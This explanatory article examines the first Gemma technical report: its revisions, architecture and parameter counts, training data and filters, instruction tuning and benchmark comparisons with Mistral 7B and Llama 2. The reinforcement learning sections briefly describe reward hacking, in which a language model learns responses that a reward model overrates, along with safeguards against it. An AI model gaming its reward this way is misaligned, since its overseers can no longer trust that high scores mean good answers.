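# The first Gemma technical report (2024): architecture, training data, filtering, benchmark results and memorization

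## The report, its versions and the design of the two models

Gemma is a family of language models that Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, develops and publishes for anyone to download. Google released the first generation on 21 February 2024 in two sizes, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, named after their approximate parameter counts in billions. According to the launch announcement, *Gemma: Introducing new state-of-the-art open models*, the models share research and technology with Gemini, Google's larger commercial models, and take their name from the Latin for "precious stone". Gemma 2 followed in June 2024, Gemma 3 in March 2025 and Gemma 4 in April 2026.

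A language model of this kind processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. Pretraining runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts the parameters little by little to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The pretrained model can continue a text, but it has not been trained specifically to respond to users. Further training to follow requests and to be safe in dialogue produces an instruction-tuned (IT) model. Google released each size in both forms, for a total of four models at launch.

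Google called the models "open" and mostly avoided "open source", a choice that Lambert (2024) welcomed in *Google ships it*. Users may download the weights, retrain them and sell products built on them, but the terms prohibit some uses. At launch, the terms also required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) objected on the day of release that a main benefit of running one's own model is protection from updates that break carefully tested prompts.

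### Four versions of one report

Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues (2024) describe the models in *Gemma: Open Models Based on Gemini Research and Technology*, a technical report with 107 authors. Google circulated it at launch and posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 13 March 2024 (v1). Revised versions followed on 10 April (v2), 11 April (v3) and 16 April (v4).

The submission history gives no reasons for the revisions, but some figures changed between versions. The clearest example is the 2B model's training data, which is given as 2 trillion tokens in v1 and 3 trillion from v2 onwards. A figure quoted from the report is therefore hard to interpret without the version number. The release of Gemma 1.1 was fairly clearly part of the reason for revising. *Gemma Family Expands with Models Tailored for Developers and Researchers* (Warkentin and Fine, 2024) announced it on 9 April, the day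 before v2, with better performance, bug fixes and more flexible terms of use. In v4, the main text reports human ratings of Gemma 1.1, and an appendix reports those of the February models, Gemma 1.0.

### Inside the models

Both models are transformer decoders. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer combines attention, which lets each position in the text draw on information from other positions, with a feedforward network, which transforms each position's vector separately. In a decoder, attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so the model cannot use the token it has to predict.

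The table compares the dimensions given in v4 with those of Mistral 7B, a rival open model from the French company Mistral AI. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues described that model in *Mistral 7B* in autumn 2023.

| | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 28 | 32 |
| Width (numbers per token vector) | 2,048 | 3,072 | 4,096 |
| Attention heads | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Key-value heads | 1 | 16 | 8 |
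| Numbers per head | 256 | 256 | 128 |
| Feedforward size, as listed | 32,768 | 49,152 | 14,336 |
| Vocabulary | 256,128 | 256,128 | 32,000 |
| Context length in tokens | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |

Google trained both Gemma models on sequences of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,100 English words by the rule of thumb in *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2024), Google's guide to the architecture. The models' vocabulary is unusually large, with about 256,000 entries, eight times as many as Mistral's, because Gemma inherits it from Gemini, whose designers wanted to cover many languages. Gemma's training text is mostly English, so many of those entries may have been of little use to it.

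Each vocabulary entry needs its own vector, called an embedding, so a vocabulary this large requires an embedding table with many parameters. A model normally uses two such tables, one to turn incoming tokens into vectors and one to turn the last layer's vectors into scores for the next token. Mesnard and colleagues use the same table for both, which saves 787 million parameters in the 7B model.

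Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so Gemma encodes it with rotary position embeddings (RoPE). Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value it takes in. RoPE rotates pairs of numbers in the queries and keys by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a head compares a query at position *m* with a key at position *n*, the effect of the rotation depends only on the distance *m* − *n*.

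The model applies RMSNorm before each attention layer and each feedforward layer. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and rescales each entry by a learned factor. This keeps the values in a steady range and makes training more stable.

The feedforward network uses an activation function called GeGLU. The network multiplies the incoming vector by two separate matrices and applies a smooth function, GELU, to one of the results. It then multiplies the two results entry by entry, so the GELU output acts as a gate on the other. A third matrix brings the product back to the model's normal width.

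From v2 onwards, but not in v1, the report specifies the "approximated version" of GeGLU, which uses the GELU function. The exact GELU of a number *x* is *x* times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. A common approximation replaces that probability with a formula based on the hyperbolic tangent. The difference is tiny. For an input of 1, TensorFlow's documentation page for *tf.keras.activations.gelu* lists 0.84134 for the exact function and 0.84119 for the approximate one.

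Bug reports from that spring probably explain the added word. Daniel and Michael Han, two brothers who make the fine-tuning software Unsloth, had noticed that public implementations of Gemma gave different loss values. *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024), dated 6 March, traces part of the discrepancy to software that computed the exact GELU where Gemma needs the approximation. Han (2024) later explained in *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* that the exact function, though mathematically better, is wrong for weights that Google trained with the approximation. The submission history does not credit the brothers, but they also reported a typing error in the report's example dialogue, a stray word after the marker that closes a turn, and that word is gone in v4. The revisers had probably seen the brothers' list or one like it.

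Other items on the list concern details that the architecture section does not mention. Google's code multiplies each embedding by the square root of the model's width. For the 7B model that is 55.4256, which the 16-bit number format bfloat16 rounds to 55.5, and an implementation has to reproduce this rounding. The same format caused larger errors in token positions. Between 4,096 and 8,192 it can represent only every thirty-second whole number, so the Keras version of Gemma treated positions 8,190 and 8,191 both as 8,192, and RoPE encoded the two tokens identically by position. People who ran Gemma in its first weeks may therefore have been judging a slightly faulty implementation.

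### How many parameters "7B" means

The report gives the 7B model 7,751,248,896 parameters outside the embeddings, and anyone can rebuild that number from the dimensions.

Each layer of the 7B model has four attention matrices, for the queries, keys, values and output. With 16 heads of 256 numbers each, attention has a width of 4,096, more than the model's width of 3,072. (Ji's guide gives head size as width divided by the number of heads, which holds for the 2B model but would give 192 for the 7B.) Each matrix has 3,072 × 4,096 entries, so the four together have 50,331,648.

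The feedforward part needs more care, because the listed size of 49,152 is ambiguous. If each branch had that width, the model would have about 14.1 billion parameters outside the embeddings. The sum comes out only if 49,152 counts both branches together, at 24,576 each. Ji prints the structure of the published model, which has exactly these two branches of 24,576. Three matrices of 3,072 × 24,576 then make 226,492,416 parameters, over four fifths of the layer. The two normalization steps add 3,072 each, and one last normalization follows the final layer:

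28 × (50,331,648 + 226,492,416 + 6,144) + 3,072 = 7,751,248,896

The same reading, with branches of 16,384, gives exactly the 2B model's figure of 1,981,884,416. The 7B model's feedforward size comparable to Mistral's 14,336 is therefore 24,576, not 49,152.

The embedding table adds 786,825,216 parameters to the larger model and 524,550,144 to the smaller, for totals of 8.54 billion and 2.51 billion. Users immediately noticed that the larger total did not match the name 7B. In *7B or 8B?*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a Google representative replied that papers and releases often leave embedding parameters out of the count, and that the model was meant for the same hardware and uses as others in the 7B class. Another user answered that the model has 7.75 billion parameters even without the embeddings, which rounds to 8 billion, and that the embeddings are part of the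 computation anyway because the model reuses them at its output.

The objection is sound. Google's *Gemma explained: RecurrentGemma architecture* notes that the "2B" in a related model's name comes from its non-embedding parameter count. Gemma 2B, with 1.98 billion non-embedding parameters, fits that rule closely. Gemma 7B's name matches neither its non-embedding count nor its total count. Lambert called it really an 8B model and thought Google "wanted to ride the comparison wave" around models of 7 billion parameters.

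Mistral 7B's parameter count is much closer to the 7 billion in its name than Gemma 7B's is. Mistral AI's announcement, *Mistral 7B* (2023), gives 7.3 billion, and Hugging Face's metadata for the published weights lists exactly 7,241,732,096. The dimensions reported by Jiang and colleagues give the same total if the input and output embedding tables are counted separately. Gemma 7B is therefore about 18% larger in total and about 11% larger excluding embeddings from both models, an advantage to consider when their benchmark scores differ by only a point or two.

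### Attention and memory

The two Gemma models differ in size and in the type of attention they use. The 7B model uses multi-head attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. The 2B model uses multi-query attention, so its eight heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values.

The difference matters most when the model is generating text. Each new token has to attend to all the earlier ones, so the software keeps their keys and values in memory instead of computing them afresh at every step. At 16-bit precision each stored number takes two bytes. For one token, the 7B model stores a key and a value in each of 28 layers for each of 16 heads, with 256 numbers apiece:

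2 × 28 × 16 × 256 × 2 bytes = 458,752 bytes, or 448 KiB

The 2B model has 18 layers and one shared set:

2 × 18 × 1 × 256 × 2 bytes = 18,432 bytes, or 18 KiB

At the full context of 8,192 tokens, the key-value cache takes 3.5 GiB for the 7B model and 144 MiB for the 2B model. Most of the difference comes from the 2B model having fewer layers and heads, but its eight heads also share one set of keys and values, which cuts the cache to an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. With a separate set for each head, the 2B model would need 144 KiB per token and 1.1 GiB at full context. That would be awkward on a phone or a cheap laptop, and Google intended this model for CPUs and on-device use.

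Sharing keys limits the attention heads, which can then differ only in their queries. Mesnard and colleagues justify the choice of multi-query attention with experiments in which it worked well at small scales, but they give no figures.

Mistral 7B uses grouped-query attention, a compromise between multi-head and multi-query attention, with 32 query heads sharing eight sets of keys and values. Its cache takes 128 KiB per token. Each layer looks back only 4,096 tokens, so the software can overwrite older entries and the cache stops growing at 512 MiB. At 8,192 tokens, Gemma 7B needs seven times as much. This is a handicap when serving many users from one graphics card, and benchmarks of answer quality don't measure it.

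Gemma's large heads also caused a practical problem because FlashAttention 2, a widely used program for fast attention, did not at first support heads of more than 192 numbers on consumer graphics cards. Daniel and Michael Han report in *2.4x faster Gemma + 58% less VRAM* (2024), published five days after the launch, that FlashAttention 2's developers had just added support because of Gemma.

### Training hardware

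Google trained both models on TPUv5e chips, its own machine-learning processors, grouped in pods of 256. The 7B model used 16 pods, or 4,096 chips, and the 2B model used two, or 512. Within each pod, Google split each copy of the 7B model across 16 chips and ran 16 copies in parallel on different portions of the data. The 2B model was not split, so each chip ran a full copy.

The Gemma report estimates that pretraining emitted about 131 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The estimate combines the data centres' hourly energy use, scaled up to allow for building and maintaining them, with hourly data on the carbon intensity of their power. The report gives neither the total energy used nor the length of the training runs, so outsiders cannot recalculate the figure. Google describes its data centres as carbon neutral, partly because it buys renewable energy and offsets, and the 131 tonnes presumably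 exclude the effect of those purchases.

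## Training data, filtering and instruction tuning

On this hardware Google trained the 7B model on 6 trillion tokens. Mesnard and colleagues describe the training text as "primarily-English data from web documents, mathematics, and code". Gemma, unlike Gemini, handles only text, and they did not aim for state-of-the-art performance in multilingual tasks. The *Gemma* model card, Google's shorter documentation page for users, gives a purpose for each kind of text. Code, for example, helps the model learn the syntax of programming languages. Neither document names a dataset or website, gives the share of each kind of text, or states when the text was collected.

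Google chose the data mixture through ablations (experiments that vary one ingredient and compare the results) on both model sizes. It also changed the mixture during training, giving more weight to "relevant, high-quality data" towards the end, but did not explain what counts as relevant or high-quality. Lambert thought that this practice mostly raises the pretrained model's benchmark scores and does little for the instruction-tuned model. Lambert quoted researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, who added instruction data late in pretraining and got nearly the same results as when they added it during fine-tuning. If the same holds for Gemma, the pretrained models' scores somewhat overstate the advantage that users of the tuned models would notice.

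### Token counts and training compute

The 2B model's training token count rose from 2 trillion in v1 of the report to 3 trillion in v2, and the report does not explain why. The 7B model's count is the same in every version. The lower 2B figure was already public at launch, since Lambert repeated it the next day. The *Gemma* model card gives a single total of 6 trillion tokens for both sizes, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

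Google probably corrected a mistake rather than pretraining the model again, since Gemma 1.1 replaced only the instruction-tuned models. If that inference is right, 3 trillion is the better figure to use.

| Model | Tokens | Parameters, with embeddings | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6 trillion | 8.54 billion | about 700 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Gemma 2B, by v1 | 2 trillion | 2.51 billion | about 800 | 3.0 × 10^22 |
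| Gemma 2B, by v2 to v4 | 3 trillion | 2.51 billion | about 1,200 | 4.5 × 10^22 |

The last column comes from a standard estimate, 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The parameter counts include the embeddings, which the model reuses at its output. The estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens inside attention, which would add roughly a tenth.

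These ratios are far above the best-known guideline for training language models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that to make the best use of training compute, parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The guideline is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that they then trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under this guideline, a model of Gemma 7B's size would be trained on about 170 billion tokens, and Google used 35 times as many.

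The Chinchilla rule gives the best model for a given amount of training computation, but it doesn't account for the computation needed to run the model afterwards. For the amount used to train Gemma 7B, the rule gives about 51 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. Such a model would probably predict text better, but it would need about six times as much computation for each token it generated, and its weights would take up about 100 GB at 16-bit precision, compared with 17 GB for Gemma 7B. Google wanted models that people could run on one graphics card or a laptop, which limited the size, and more training was an obvious way to improve a model of that size. Each additional trillion tokens helps less than the one before, but the developer only has to train on them once.

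Lambert argues that comparisons of open models should account for both parameters and tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or roughly 300 per parameter for the 7B version, so Gemma 7B had nearly four times as much training compute as Llama 2 7B. Lambert had only a rumour that Mistral 7B was trained on 8 trillion tokens.

### Outside evidence about the data

Gemma's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, provides a little indirect evidence about its training data. It is a subset of Gemini's tokenizer, which Google built with its SentencePiece library. It splits numbers into single digits, keeps extra spaces and falls back on bytes for unknown characters. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate the mixture of text used to build a tokenizer, and analyses Gemma's among others.

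Their method works on tokenizers that use byte-pair encoding. To build one, software starts from single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text, merges that pair into a new token and repeats. The order of the merges therefore reflects how frequent the pairs were. For instance, an early merge of a semicolon and a line break indicates that the text contained a lot of program code.

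Hayase and colleagues collected sample texts in 116 categories and counted the pairs in each after every merge. If category *i* makes up a share α_i of the tokenizer's training text, and c_i(p) is how often pair *p* occurs in that category's sample, then the pair *m* that the software actually merged must satisfy, against every rival pair *p*:

Σ α_i c_i(m) ≥ Σ α_i c_i(p)

Sample texts never match the originals exactly, so no set of shares satisfies all these conditions. A linear program finds the shares with the smallest total violation. For Gemma, the result is about 46% English, 28% other natural languages and 26% code. The English part consists of web text (25.6% of the total), books (12.8%), academic writing (4.3%) and Wikipedia (3.0%).

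These shares describe the text used to train Gemini's tokenizer, and Gemma's training text may be quite different. For Llama, Hayase and colleagues infer that books made up 23.1% of the tokenizer's training data, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model's. The method is also less accurate for tokenizers that start from characters, as Gemma's does. In tests on mixtures of ten languages, the typical error was about 0.9 percentage points for these tokenizers and about 0.015 for those that start from bytes. Mathematics is not one of the categories, and the method cannot identify particular documents or show what Google filtered out.

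The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Google has published one for Gemma 4, titled *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). The AI Accountability Lab's tracker of these summaries, *GPAI Training Transparency*, does not list the first Gemma. Google may still have time to publish a summary for it, since providers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the EU market before August 2025, according to the Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2025).

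A training data summary for the first Gemma might not add much. Google's summary for Gemma 4 lists "publicly available websites across educational, government, legal, and research sectors" where the template calls for the most relevant domain names. AIAL graded that summary C+ for transparency and C for usefulness.

California's law AB 2013 also applies to older systems. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers to post documentation of the training data for current and future generative AI systems available to Californians, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The law firm Goodwin (2025) counts Google among the developers the law covers. It is unclear whether Google has posted anything about the first Gemma.

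### The filters

Google filtered the pretraining text for several purposes. It does not report, for any of the filters, thresholds, amounts removed, error rates or a comparison with a model trained on unfiltered text.

Google used automated techniques to remove "certain personal information and other sensitive data". It does not specify which kinds, and the word "certain" implies that some personal information stayed in. The risks section of the *Gemma* model card omits this qualification and describes the data as "filtered for removal of PII" (personally identifiable information). Automated tools often look for patterns, such as the format of an email address, so they can miss private details that have no fixed format. Google later tested the models and found that they had memorized some potentially personal data despite the filter.

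Google used heuristics and classifiers to filter out harmful or low-quality content. Heuristics are fixed rules, such as a limit on repeated lines or a list of banned words. A classifier is a model that scores each document, and the developer discards those on the wrong side of a threshold. A strict threshold for harm can also remove medical advice or news reports about violence, while a loose one lets harmful text through. Mesnard and colleagues give neither the threshold nor a definition of harm, so readers can't judge which error was more common. They also mention measuring biases in the pretraining data, but give no results.

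Google removed all its evaluation sets from Gemma's training mixture and ran "targeted contamination analyses" to look for leaks. A search for matching text can easily find exact copies of test questions, but it can miss reworded questions or forum posts that discuss the answers. Google does not describe how it matched texts or what the analyses found, so it is unclear how much contamination affected the scores.

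A model recites when it reproduces passages of its training text. Mesnard and colleagues write that they reduced the risk of recitation "by minimizing proliferation of sensitive outputs", which describes an aim more than a method. Deleting duplicates is one obvious method, because models memorize repeated text more readily. Google lists deduplication among its measures for Gemma 4, but the first Gemma report mentions it only for the synthetic examples used in instruction tuning.

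The filter for child sexual abuse material appears only in the *Gemma* model card. According to the card, Google applied it "at multiple stages in the data preparation process", but the technique is not described. Gemma's training data was all text, so the common practice of comparing images with a database of known material would not have been enough.

### Why filtering matters more with open weights

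A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen prompts and responses, and can withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but Google cannot do either with downloaded copies of Gemma. Mesnard and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot stop bad actors from fine-tuning the models for malicious purposes, even though the terms of use forbid it. It takes fairly little compute to fine-tune a model to stop refusing harmful requests, but adding knowledge that the model never acquired should be harder. This is the main argument for filtering pretraining data.

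Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this argument in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the subject, and they resisted fine-tuning meant to teach it, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in a prompt, so filtering gives little protection when a model has a search tool.

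The experiment used a purpose-built filter on one narrow subject, so it is weak evidence that Gemma's broader filters worked. But it shows that researchers can measure a filter's effect at Gemma 7B's scale.

Google judged that releasing Gemma would have a "negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio", because more capable systems were already available. It was confident that the benefits outweighed the risks, but acknowledged that the release was irreversible and that the harms of open models were not yet well defined.

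### Supervised fine-tuning

Google instruction-tuned the pretrained models in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to reproduce good responses to sample prompts. The prompts and responses were all in English, some written by people and others generated by models. Mesnard and colleagues do not say how many examples there were, what share was synthetic or which models generated the synthetic ones.

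Google used a larger model as a judge to choose between mixtures of fine-tuning examples. It fine-tuned a test model on a candidate mixture and had this model and a baseline model answer the same held-out prompts. The judge then compared each pair of answers, presented in random order, and chose the better one. Separate sets of prompts tested abilities such as instruction following, factuality, creativity and safety. Google gave the judge written criteria and had it reason step by step so that its choices would better match human preferences.

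Random order prevents the judge from systematically favouring whichever answer comes first. It does not address other known weaknesses of such judges, including a preference for long answers or for a style like their own. The report does not name the judge model or give its rate of agreement with human raters.

Google also removed duplicate synthetic examples and those containing certain personal information, unsafe or toxic responses, or "mistaken self-identification data", presumably responses in which a model wrongly describes what it is. It kept some examples that encourage the model to attribute claims to the text in its prompt, to hedge, and to refuse when it might otherwise invent an answer. Mesnard and colleagues report that these examples improved factuality without harming other results, but they give no figures.

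All the examples use a fixed format, with special tokens marking where each turn begins and ends and whether it belongs to the user or the model. If software leaves these tokens out, the model will usually still produce coherent text, but probably of worse quality, because it was tuned only on dialogue that included them.

### Reinforcement learning

The second stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compared pairs of responses in English, and Google used their choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a score *r*. The training assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

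P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Google then trained the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. To guard against this and to tune the training settings, Google again used a high-capacity model to compare responses with those of baseline models. In the report, this high-capacity model is a rater separate from the reward model, though Lambert took its use as confirmation that Google uses large reward models.

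The description of the reinforcement learning algorithm differs between versions of the report. In v1 it is "a variant of REINFORCE", a method from 1992 that samples a response, scores it and makes it more or less probable according to the score. A penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, keeps the model close to its starting point. From v2 onwards, the algorithm is described only as "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm", with no name or further detail.

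*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) named the algorithm three months later, reporting that Google used its algorithm, J-BOND, to fine-tune Gemma 1.1 2B and 7B. This identification is reliable because Sessa and Dadashi are also core contributors to the Gemma report. It does not apply to Gemma 1.0, for which REINFORCE, given in v1, is still the best description. A reader of v4 alone would therefore misunderstand how Google tuned the February models.

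BOND stands for "Best-of-N Distillation". A simple way to get better answers from a model is to draw *N* responses and keep the one with the highest reward, but this makes every answer *N* times as expensive. BOND trains the model so that a single response is about as good as the best of *N*. If *q* is the share of the original model's responses that score no higher than a given response, and any single response is rare, picking the best of *N* multiplies that response's probability by:

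N × q^(N−1)

With *N* = 4, a response of median quality becomes half as likely, and one better than 90% of the others becomes almost three times as likely. The formula uses only the ranking of responses, not the size of the gaps between their scores. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward hacking harder.

J-BOND reaches large values of *N* in small steps. For each prompt, it draws one response from the model being trained and two from an "anchor", a copy whose weights move slightly towards the model's after each training step. It trains the model to imitate the better of the anchor's two responses, and penalizes the model's own response if it scores below both. The best of two responses from a model that already gives best-of-two quality is equivalent to the best of four from the original, so the improvements compound.

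Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE on Gemma 7B, using four strengths of KL penalty for REINFORCE. J-BOND achieved higher reward than REINFORCE at all four strengths for the same amount of change from the starting model. Both methods were optimizing the reward model that produced these scores, so the result alone is limited evidence of better answers, but the researchers also report gains on several benchmarks.

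## Benchmark results against Llama 2 and Mistral 7B

Google ran the pretrained models on 18 public benchmarks and compared their scores with those of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. It evaluated the instruction-tuned models with human raters and a separate set of safety benchmarks. According to the abstract of the *Gemma* report, Gemma "outperforms similarly sized open models on 11 out of 18 text-based tasks".

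### How Google compared the models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a standard method for marking the answers. The score also depends on how the tester words the prompt and how many solved examples ("shots") come before each question. A comparison is most reliable when one tester runs every model in the same way, which Google did only in part.

Google ran none of the tests on Llama 2, so the Llama 2 scores are those Meta reported in its own paper. Google cited "restrictive licensing" without naming the term at issue, which may have been the requirement that companies with more than 700 million monthly users get Meta's permission. For Mistral 7B, Google ran seven of the 18 tests itself and apparently took the other eleven scores from published results. On four benchmarks, including BBH, it followed Mistral AI's test procedure as closely as it could. On most of the others, it used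 its procedure for Gemini.

The table shows results for eight of the 18 tests. Asterisks mark the Mistral scores that Google produced. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GSM8K has school arithmetic word problems, and MATH has harder competition problems. HumanEval and MBPP require the model to write short programs. TriviaQA and Natural Questions test factual recall, and BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks.

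| Test (% correct) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.3 | 54.8 | 62.5 | 42.3 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K | 14.6 | 28.7 | 35.4* | 17.7 | 46.4 |
| MATH | 2.5 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 11.8 | 24.3 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 18.3 | 26.2 | 22.0 | 32.3 |
| MBPP | 20.8 | 30.6 | 40.2* | 29.2 | 44.4 |
| TriviaQA | 72.1 | 79.6 | 62.5 | 53.2 | 63.4 |
| Natural Questions | 25.7 | 31.2 | 23.2 | 12.5 | 23.0 |
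| BBH | 32.6 | 39.4 | 56.1* | 35.2 | 55.1 |
| Average of all 18, recalculated | 46.9 | 52.4 | 54.5 | 45.0 | 56.9 |

The last row needed recalculating because versions 1 and 2 of the report gave Gemma 7B an average of 56.4, which does not match the 18 scores. Version 4 gives the correct average, 56.9, but the model card (Google, 2024) still lists 56.4. The error hardly affects the comparison, since version 1 also put Mistral's average about half a point too low.

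### Recounting the 11 wins

Gemma 7B has the highest score outright on ten of the 18 tests. The eleventh win is presumably BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which Gemma and Mistral both scored 83.2. Of the other seven tests, Mistral did better than Gemma on PIQA, WinoGrande, ARC-c and BBH, and one of the Llama 2 models did better on OpenBookQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Leaving out Llama 2 13B, which is not really "similarly sized", does not change the count.

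Gemma 7B averages ten points higher than Llama 2 7B. Much of this gap is probably due to training compute, since Gemma used nearly four times as much. Gemma also used about twice as much compute as Llama 2 13B, which makes its higher MMLU score than that model less surprising.

The exception is factual recall, where Gemma 7B scored 8.7 points below Llama 2 7B and 16.2 below Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, despite being trained on three times as many tokens. Differences in test procedure may explain some of the gap, because the Llama 2 scores were copied from elsewhere. The pattern is stronger in Gemma 2B, which beats Llama 2 7B on both mathematics tests and both coding tests with little more than a third of the parameters, but scores less than half as much on Natural Questions.

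### Where the lead over Mistral comes from

Mistral 7B is the closer rival. Across the 18 tests, Gemma 7B's scores add up to 41.9 points more than Mistral's, an average lead of 2.3 points. The four mathematics and coding tests supply most of it:

11.0 (GSM8K) + 11.6 (MATH) + 6.1 (HumanEval) + 4.2 (MBPP) = 32.9

On the other 14 tests, Gemma leads by 9.0 points in total, an average of 0.64 points per test. This lead depends on two tests of everyday reasoning, SIQA and CommonsenseQA, where Gemma is ahead by 4.8 and 5.0 points. Google itself ran both tests on Mistral. On the remaining twelve, Mistral is ahead by 0.8 points in total, so the two models are practically level, although Gemma is larger.

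Hugging Face ran six tests on both models independently, and the results appear in the same report.

| Test | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma's lead | Gemma's lead in Google's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.2 | 64.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| ARC-c | 60.0 | 61.9 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 83.3 | 82.2 | −1.1 | 0.2 |
| WinoGrande | 78.4 | 79.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 42.2 | 44.8 | 2.6 | not included |
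| GSM8K | 37.8 | 50.9 | 13.1 | 11.0 |

GSM8K again accounts for three quarters of the total lead. On ARC-c, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the model that scores higher in Hugging Face's tests scores lower in Google's table. Several of the wins depend on how the tester set up the prompt, so counting wins is a poor way to compare these two models.

Google later measured this sensitivity in *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on the next generation, by running MMLU with 12 combinations of prompt format and scoring method. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.7 points for Gemma 7B and 6.9 for Mistral 7B. Gemma's 1.8-point lead on MMLU could easily look quite different in another format. Its stability is still a practical advantage, since users don't all write prompts in the same way.

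The comparison also depends on the choice of tests. *Gemma 2* includes DROP, a reading test that was not among the original 18, and Mistral 7B leads Gemma 7B on it by 63.8 to 56.3. In the same table, Gemma 7B leads on BBH by 59.0 to 56.0, having trailed before, but only because Google replaced Gemma's score with one from a different procedure that adds about four points and left Mistral's essentially unchanged.

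### Checks on the mathematics scores

Much of Gemma's lead comes from mathematics and coding, so it matters whether test questions leaked into the training data. Google removed the evaluation sets but published no results from its search for leaks. The best outside evidence on leakage concerns GSM8K.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. The data company Scale AI paid people to write the problems without help from language models, and did not publish them at first. A model that had memorized GSM8K answers should do worse on the new problems. The two sets seem about equally hard for people, who solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes.

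| Tester and prompt | Questions | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | GSM8K | 46.4 | 35.4 | 11.0 |
| Hugging Face | GSM8K | 50.9 | 37.8 | 13.1 |
| Scale AI, standard prompt | GSM8K | 51.9 | 39.1 | 12.8 |
| Scale AI, standard prompt | GSM1k (new) | 47.6 | 36.4 | 11.2 |
| Scale AI, alternative prompt | GSM8K | 56.8 | 43.1 | 13.7 |
| Scale AI, alternative prompt | GSM1k (new) | 53.2 | 42.0 | 11.2 |

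Gemma 7B scored lower on the new questions than on GSM8K, by 4.3 points with the standard prompt and 3.6 with the alternative. Zhang and colleagues count Gemma among the model families with a mild tendency to do better on GSM8K. They report a p-value of 0.014 for the larger drop and describe the test as two-tailed, but 0.014 is the one-tailed value. The two-tailed value would be about 0.028. With 63 models in the comparison, a single p-value of that size is weak evidence of leakage. Mistral's drops were smaller, but the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

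Gemma 7B still leads Mistral 7B on unseen questions, by 11.2 points with either prompt, which is almost exactly the lead Google reported for GSM8K. Gemma 7B was therefore better at school arithmetic than Mistral 7B, regardless of what it may have memorized.

Gemma's better results could partly reflect training for the kinds of task in the benchmarks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes training on leaked benchmark questions from legitimate practice on similar tasks. Such practice can include adding question-and-answer text to the pretraining data or choosing the data mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. The paper cites Gemma as an example of the second method because Google chose the model's data mixture through ablations.

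Researchers compared 56 pretrained models and estimated how much better those trained after November 2023 did than older ones with the same training compute. The newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant data, about 30 million tokens of multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 200 million tokens of mathematics for GSM8K. Afterwards the difference was 0.5 points on each test and no longer statistically significant. Fine-tuning only some of the older models on this data produced a similar gap between them and the other older models.

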